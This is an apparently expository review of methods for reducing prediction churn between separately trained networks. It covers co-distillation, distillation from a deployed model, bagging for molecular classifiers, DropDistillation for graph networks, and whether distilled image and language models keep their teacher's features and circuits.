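Separately trained networks match each other's predictions only because they learn from similar data. Developers can also train for agreement directly, by penalising a network when its outputs differ from those of another network. This usually reduces churn, but most studies of churn don't measure whether it also makes the networks use the same features.

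### Co-distillation

Bhojanapalli and colleagues train two networks with different starting weights at the same time, using the combined loss

$$L(w_1) + L(w_2) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\text{KL}\big(f_1(x_i)\,\|\,f_2(x_i)\big) + \text{KL}\big(f_2(x_i)\,\|\,f_1(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary classification loss, $n$ is the number of training images, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one network gives fox, dog and cat the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The two divergences add up to 0.18, and training can reduce this by moving either network's predictions towards the other's. After training, the developer keeps one network and discards the other. Training takes twice as much computation as usual, but running the finished network takes no more.

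The reported churn is measured between networks from separately trained pairs, so no penalty pushed these networks to agree with each other. They still agree more, probably because each network moves towards the average of its own pair, and Summers and Dinneen found that averages vary less between runs.

The table compares co-distillation with a method that takes more compute, which trains two networks separately and then distils their average into a third. The last column shows results with an added term that rewards confident predictions. This term had little effect on its own.

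| Data set | Ordinary training | Student of a two-network average | Co-distillation | Co-distillation with entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| SVHN | 14.3% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 7.8% |
| ImageNet | 15.2% | 12.9% | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.8% | 18.9% | 17.7% | 17.1% |
| iNaturalist | 27.0% | 25.3% | 21.7% | 21.0% |

Accuracy also improved, but not enough to explain the drop in churn. On ImageNet, co-distillation reduced the error rate by only 3% (from 24.0% to 23.3%) but churn by 25%.

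Much of the additional agreement on ImageNet comes from both runs misclassifying an image in the same way. With ordinary training, two runs assign different wrong classes to about 630 of every 10,000 images. By the same calculation, co-distillation lowers this number to about 360, and the drop accounts for roughly 70% of its total reduction in churn. The entropy term lowers the number to about 440, which accounts for 45% of its reduction.

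The form of the penalty also affects how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. An older version based on cross-entropy reduced churn on ImageNet almost as much as the symmetric penalty, to 11.6%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 3.7 to 12.0 percentage points. With the symmetric penalty, the gap was 2.4 points.

### Distillation from the model in service

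A company that replaces a classifier wants the new model to agree with the one already in use, which it can no longer change. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) shows that ordinary distillation solves a version of this problem. This is a different group from the one that linked churn to calibration.

Let $g(x)$ be the old model's probabilities and $p(x)$ the true probabilities of the classes. The company wants the new model $h$ to have the lowest possible loss while its average divergence from $g$ stays below a limit $\varepsilon$. One can replace the limit with a price $\mu$ on each unit of divergence. With cross-entropy as the loss and KL divergence as the measure of churn, the total cost is then, apart from a constant,

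$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x \sum_c \big(p_c(x) + \mu\, g_c(x)\big)\log h_c(x).$$

This is smallest when

$$h(x) = \lambda\, p(x) + (1-\lambda)\, g(x), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1+\mu}.$$

The best model under the limit therefore predicts a blend of the true probabilities and the old model's predictions. If an animal is a fox with probability 0.8 and the old model predicts 0.4, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ the new model should predict 0.6. A stricter limit means a higher penalty for differing from the old model, which moves the blend closer to the old model's predictions.

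Distillation produces the same blend without an explicit limit. It trains the new model on targets that combine the label, with weight $\lambda$, and the old model's probabilities, with weight $1-\lambda$. Over many similar inputs, the labels average to $p(x)$, so the targets average to the formula above.

The limit applies to the divergence between probabilities, so near ties can still change class without exceeding it. The exact formula for the equivalence assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. For limited data, Jiang and colleagues prove an approximate version. It requires a bounded loss, training results that carry over to new data, and a set of allowed models that includes the old model and every average of allowed models. Networks of a fixed size generally don't meet the last condition, because reproducing the average of two networks usually takes a larger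 one. Cross-entropy, which they use in their experiments, is bounded only if something keeps the probabilities away from zero. The theorem explains why distillation suits the task but doesn't guarantee a particular churn rate for a real network.

It also helps explain why an earlier method did worse. Cormier and colleagues had proposed copying the old model only on training examples that it classifies correctly. Suppose a blurred photograph could show either a fox or a dog, and the old model correctly gives fox a probability of 0.6 and dog 0.4. In 60% of such cases the label is fox, and the new model's target is (0.6, 0.4). In the other 40% the label is dog, and at the method's most extreme setting the target is (0, 1). The average target is (0.36, 0.64), so the new model predicts dog, even though fox is more likely. Distillation would keep the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4.

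In the main experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 examples and its successor on those plus 1,000 new ones. For each method, they report the lowest churn at which the successor was at least as accurate as a network retrained from scratch.

| Data set | Retrained from scratch | Co-distillation | Copying correct predictions only | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.3% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
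| Electricity | 18.2% | 14.9% | 18.2% | 9.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18.5% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.0% | 44.6% | 45.8% | 29.1% |

Distillation had the lowest churn in 84% of the combinations of tabular data set and network size when there were 1,000 initial examples, but in only 52% when there were 100. Co-distillation was at a disadvantage because the comparison measured agreement with a fixed predecessor, while co-distillation is designed to make new models agree with each other.

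### Molecules and resampled training data

A laboratory building its first classifier has no old model to copy, and its training set may be so small that a different sample of molecules would change many predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka measured this cross-sample churn on nine chemistry data sets, with tasks such as predicting whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier. For each data set, they trained ten small networks, each on a new bootstrap (a sample drawn with replacement from the training data), and compared all 45 pairs.

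Depending on the data set, two runs differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points but predicted different classes for 8.0% to 21.8% of test examples. Predictions for rare classes were often less stable. In one data set where 78% of molecules cross the blood–brain barrier, churn was 5.2% for those that do and 18.0% for those that don't.

Chemists use a model's rankings as well as its predicted classes, because laboratories often test the highest-ranked molecules. On AMES, a toxicity data set, the top-ten lists from two runs shared less than one molecule on average. Yet 89% of the molecules on these lists were true positives, so the runs mostly differed in which true positives they ranked highest.

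Prastalo and Jablonka then compared ways to reduce churn. A deep ensemble averages five networks trained from different seeds on the same bootstrap sample. Bagging averages networks that are each trained on their own bootstrap sample. Twin-bootstrap, their new method, trains two networks on separate bootstrap samples with a penalty like the one in co-distillation, and averages their outputs.

| Data set | Training examples | Single network | Deep ensemble of five | Bagging, two networks | Bagging, five networks | Twin-bootstrap |
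|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI | 304 | 16.8% | 17.0% | 12.8% | 8.4% | 14.1% |
| CYP2D6 | 427 | 13.3% | 13.4% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Pgp | 780 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| BACE | 968 | 16.1% | 15.8% | 13.4% | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| TADF | 1,007 | 12.7% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| MOF-thermal | 1,251 | 21.8% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 11.3% | 7.7% |
| BBB-Martins | 1,300 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
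| BBBP | 1,305 | 8.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| AMES | 4,658 | 15.2% | 14.6% | 11.2% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

Averaging over seeds made little difference except on MOF-thermal. This is consistent with Summers and Dinneen's finding that averaging reduces churn, because their runs all used the same training data. If the seed contributes variance $s$ to the outputs and the data contributes $d$, averaging five networks trained on the same bootstrap sample reduces the total only to $s/5 + d$, whereas averaging five trained on separate bootstrap samples reduces it to $(s+d)/5$. On most of these data sets, $d$ is evidently larger than $s$.

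Bagging with five networks cut churn by 40% to 54%. These figures, like those in the table, come from one train-test split, although the paper describes its main results as averages over three. On the other two splits, the reduction ranged from 35% to 62%. Twin-bootstrap takes about as much compute to train as bagging with two networks and had lower churn on every data set except DILI.

However, the comparison favours bagging and twin-bootstrap. A single network or a deep ensemble is trained on one bootstrap sample, which contains about 63% of the distinct training examples. The two samples used for a twin pair together contain about 86%, and the five used for a bagged group contain more than 99%, so two bagged groups are trained on almost identical data. With hundreds of networks per group, measured churn would fall to nearly zero, even if a laboratory that collected new molecules would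 still get different predictions. A fairer test would give each run a single sample and let bagging resample only within it. The reductions in churn would probably be smaller.

A strong penalty can also produce agreement by preventing the networks from learning. Prastalo and Jablonka chose the penalty's strength on BACE and used it unchanged on the other data sets, including MOF-thermal, where it lowered accuracy by 7.1 percentage points. At the same strength, a graph network's churn on BACE fell from 23.0% to 7.1%, but its accuracy fell from 74% to 58%, barely better than always predicting the more common class. A penalty one thirtieth as strong kept accuracy at about 75% and still cut churn to 11.1%.

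### Ranking molecules by their risk of changing class

Someone who cannot replace a model can still check its least stable predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka suggest training one more network on a new bootstrap sample and ranking molecules by how much the two networks disagree. A chemist who reviews the top 30% of this ranking covers 48% to 83% of the class changes between the ten runs, depending on the data set. A random 30% would cover about 30%.

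The paper's introduction gives a range of 58% to 100% for a single extra run, but its results section shows that this higher range requires all ten runs. Even the lower range may be slightly optimistic, because the ranking comes from two of the ten runs whose changes it is used to predict.

A single network's uncertainty takes no extra computation and is nearly as useful as disagreement on some data sets. The 10% of molecules with the highest uncertainty accounted for 21% to 47% of the changes, compared with 25% to 60% for the 10% with the most disagreement. Prastalo and Jablonka also warn that a model can look equally stable when its predictions are consistently wrong.

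### Removing the same edges for teacher and student

The methods so far compare only outputs, so they could make predictions match even if the networks rely on different features. Roth and Liebig wanted a student network to agree with its teacher and give the same neighbours the same influence. Minimising Influence Difference directly would require computing too many gradients, so they developed an approximation called DropDistillation.

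At each training step, DropDistillation removes each edge of the graph with 20% probability and scales up the rest. It removes the same edges for both networks and penalises the squared difference between their class scores. Once this loss stops falling, training finishes with ordinary distillation on the full graph.

Suppose a node has three neighbours with the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The teacher weights them 25%, 50% and 25%, and the student weights them 45%, 10% and 45%. Both compute 2, so ordinary distillation doesn't change the student's weights. If the edge to the third neighbour is removed and the other two weights are scaled up to total 100%, the teacher computes 1.67 and the student 1.18. The student can reduce this difference by weighting the neighbours more like the teacher.

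Roth and Liebig support the method with an approximation for small changes. Let $T$ and $S$ be the teacher's and student's scores for one node and class, $A$ the strengths of the edges, and $\Delta$ a random change in them that averages zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(T(A+\Delta) - S(A+\Delta))^2\big] \approx (T(A) - S(A))^2 + \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\nabla_A T - \nabla_A S)\cdot\Delta\big)^2\Big].$$

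The last term is zero if both scores respond to changes in the edges in the same way. But removing an edge is not a small change, and Influence Difference is defined using gradients with respect to node inputs, which differ from gradients with respect to edges.

The method can't even detect the difference between the two networks in Roth and Liebig's proof that zero churn is compatible with a high Influence Difference. In the proof, two neighbours have identical inputs, and one network weights them 0.9 and 0.1 while the other weights them 0.1 and 0.9. Removing either edge gives the remaining neighbour the full weight in both networks, so the networks' outputs still match.

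### Lower churn without a test of influence

In the main experiments, Roth and Liebig trained one large graph attention network per data set as the teacher and five much smaller ones as students. Churn here means disagreement between a student and its teacher. To separate better agreement from better accuracy, the table also gives normalised churn, which is calculated from the average accuracies. The best rival is the competing method with the lowest churn on each graph.

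| Graph | Plain student | Best rival | DropDistillation | Normalised churn, best rival | Normalised churn, DropDistillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 38.3% | 21.6% | 19.1% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Physics | 10.3% | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| WikiCS | 16.9% | 9.2% | 9.0% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Photo | 22.3% | 16.7% | 15.1% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| CiteSeer | 29.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| PPI | 9.0% | 9.0% | 8.8% | – | – |

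DropDistillation had the lowest churn on all six data sets. But on Computers, its students were 80.0% accurate, compared with 77.5% for the best rival's students, and this difference accounts for its entire advantage in churn. After normalisation, it had a clear lead only on Physics and Photo.

Results were mixed when the students were GCNs. Compared with a plain student, churn fell from 44.8% to 22.4% on Photo and from 57.0% to 39.4% on Computers, but rose from 10.8% to 15.1% on Physics and from 41.5% to 51.7% on CiteSeer. Roth and Liebig suggest that a GCN may be unable to imitate a teacher that learns its weights on neighbours, because a GCN's weights on neighbours are fixed. That doesn't fully explain the CiteSeer result. Ordinary distillation trains the student to copy the teacher's outputs, yet churn with it was even higher there, at 60.1%.

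Roth and Liebig report Influence Difference only for networks trained without distillation, and report accuracy and churn for the distilled ones. Their experiments therefore don't show that the students came to rely on the same neighbours as the teacher, which was the purpose of the method. The thinned graphs may have helped only by providing more varied examples of the teacher's behaviour. One test would be to measure Influence Difference between teacher and student before and after DropDistillation. A better one would be to remove edges that were never removed during either network's training and compare how the two networks' predictions change.

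### Image features after output matching

Studies of image classifiers come closer to answering the question, although most of them distil a large network into a smaller one instead of comparing retrained copies. In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to a class score. They measured how well the heat map matched the outline of the object, using only images that a network classified correctly. The large network scored 88.8, while the smaller one distilled from it, with about one fiftieth of the parameters, scored 78.7.

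When training also penalised differences between the two networks' heat maps, the student's score rose to 88.1. But because the penalty and the test both use heat maps, the student may have learned to produce similar maps without depending on the same regions. Park and colleagues also found lower scores than the original's when they made networks smaller by removing weights (84.1) or channels (80.0), so the drop to 78.7 isn't specific to distillation.

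Output matching does pass on some of the teacher's other properties. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) compared distilled students with students of the same design trained independently. The distilled students' heat maps were closer to the teacher's more often than the independent students' were. The researchers also tested predictions on photographs with altered colours. A teacher trained to ignore such changes kept its prediction for 92.5% of the photographs, and an independent student for 71.3%. A distilled student, whose own training included no colour changes, kept its prediction for 82.1%, about halfway between the two.

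The teacher's weaknesses carried over less strongly. Of the images altered to fool the teacher, 44.2% also fooled an independent student, and 48% to 52% fooled distilled students. Images altered to fool an unrelated network affected both kinds of student about equally, so the increase seems to come from the particular teacher. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, a teacher's scores for the wrong classes contain traces of the features it has learned, which is one possible reason its outputs can carry such information. But little carried over from a transformer teacher to a convolutional student, which Ojha and colleagues suggest is because the two designs differ too much.

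Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, tested whether training a student to match its teacher's explanations as well as its outputs brings their predictions closer together. Their loss adds a penalty for differences between the two models' explanation heat maps. The table shows agreement on ImageNet between a 34-layer teacher and an 18-layer student.

| Training of the student | 50 images per class | 200 images per class | All images |
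|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 24.8% | 50.2% | 76.8% |
| Matching outputs | 55.5% | 71.9% | 81.2% |
| Matching outputs and heat maps | 61.7% | 73.2% | 81.6% |

When the student was trained on all the images, adding the heat maps raised agreement by only 0.4 percentage points and did not change accuracy. Agreement on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor measure of whether the student relies on the same parts of an image as the teacher.

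Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained students on photographs of birds in which the background strongly predicts the class, using a teacher trained to ignore the background. A student can match this teacher's outputs on such photographs by using either the bird or the background. When the relationship was reversed in the test images, students trained to match the teacher's heat maps as well as its outputs were more accurate and agreed with the teacher more often than students trained to match only its outputs. This result shows that the students' predictions depended on different features, which a comparison of heat maps does not show.

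### Circuits in distilled language models

Researchers can compare the procedures that language models use as well as their features. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2. The study used two tasks for which earlier work had identified the circuit, meaning the attention heads and other parts of the network that produce the answer.

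In the first task, the model reads that an event lasted from a year such as 1732 to "17" and has to complete the second year with a number above 32. GPT-2 was right 94.0% of the time and the student, DistilGPT-2, 87.3%. A head in GPT-2's layer 9 that compares the years had a close counterpart in the student's layer 4, with an average correlation of 0.945 between their attention patterns. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation moved the mechanism to an earlier layer. A simpler explanation is that the student inherited it, since DistilGPT-2 started as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2 and the two heads have the same number within their layers.

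The second task is to continue a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to" with the right name. GPT-2 chose correctly 94.8% of the time and the student 35.2%, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka found no head in the student that performed the same function as GPT-2's name-selecting heads. The student's overall ability to predict text did not reveal this failure. But the two models' outputs on this task are very different, so the loss of the circuit is not an example of models reaching the same answers through different procedures.

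In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) studied the same two models and larger pairs. They report that students reorganise, compress or discard parts of the teacher's circuits and often depend more heavily on the few components that remain. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a training term meant to prevent this by aligning selected components of the student with the teacher's. Students trained this way performed better than students trained on outputs alone, and their internal mechanisms were closer to the teacher's.
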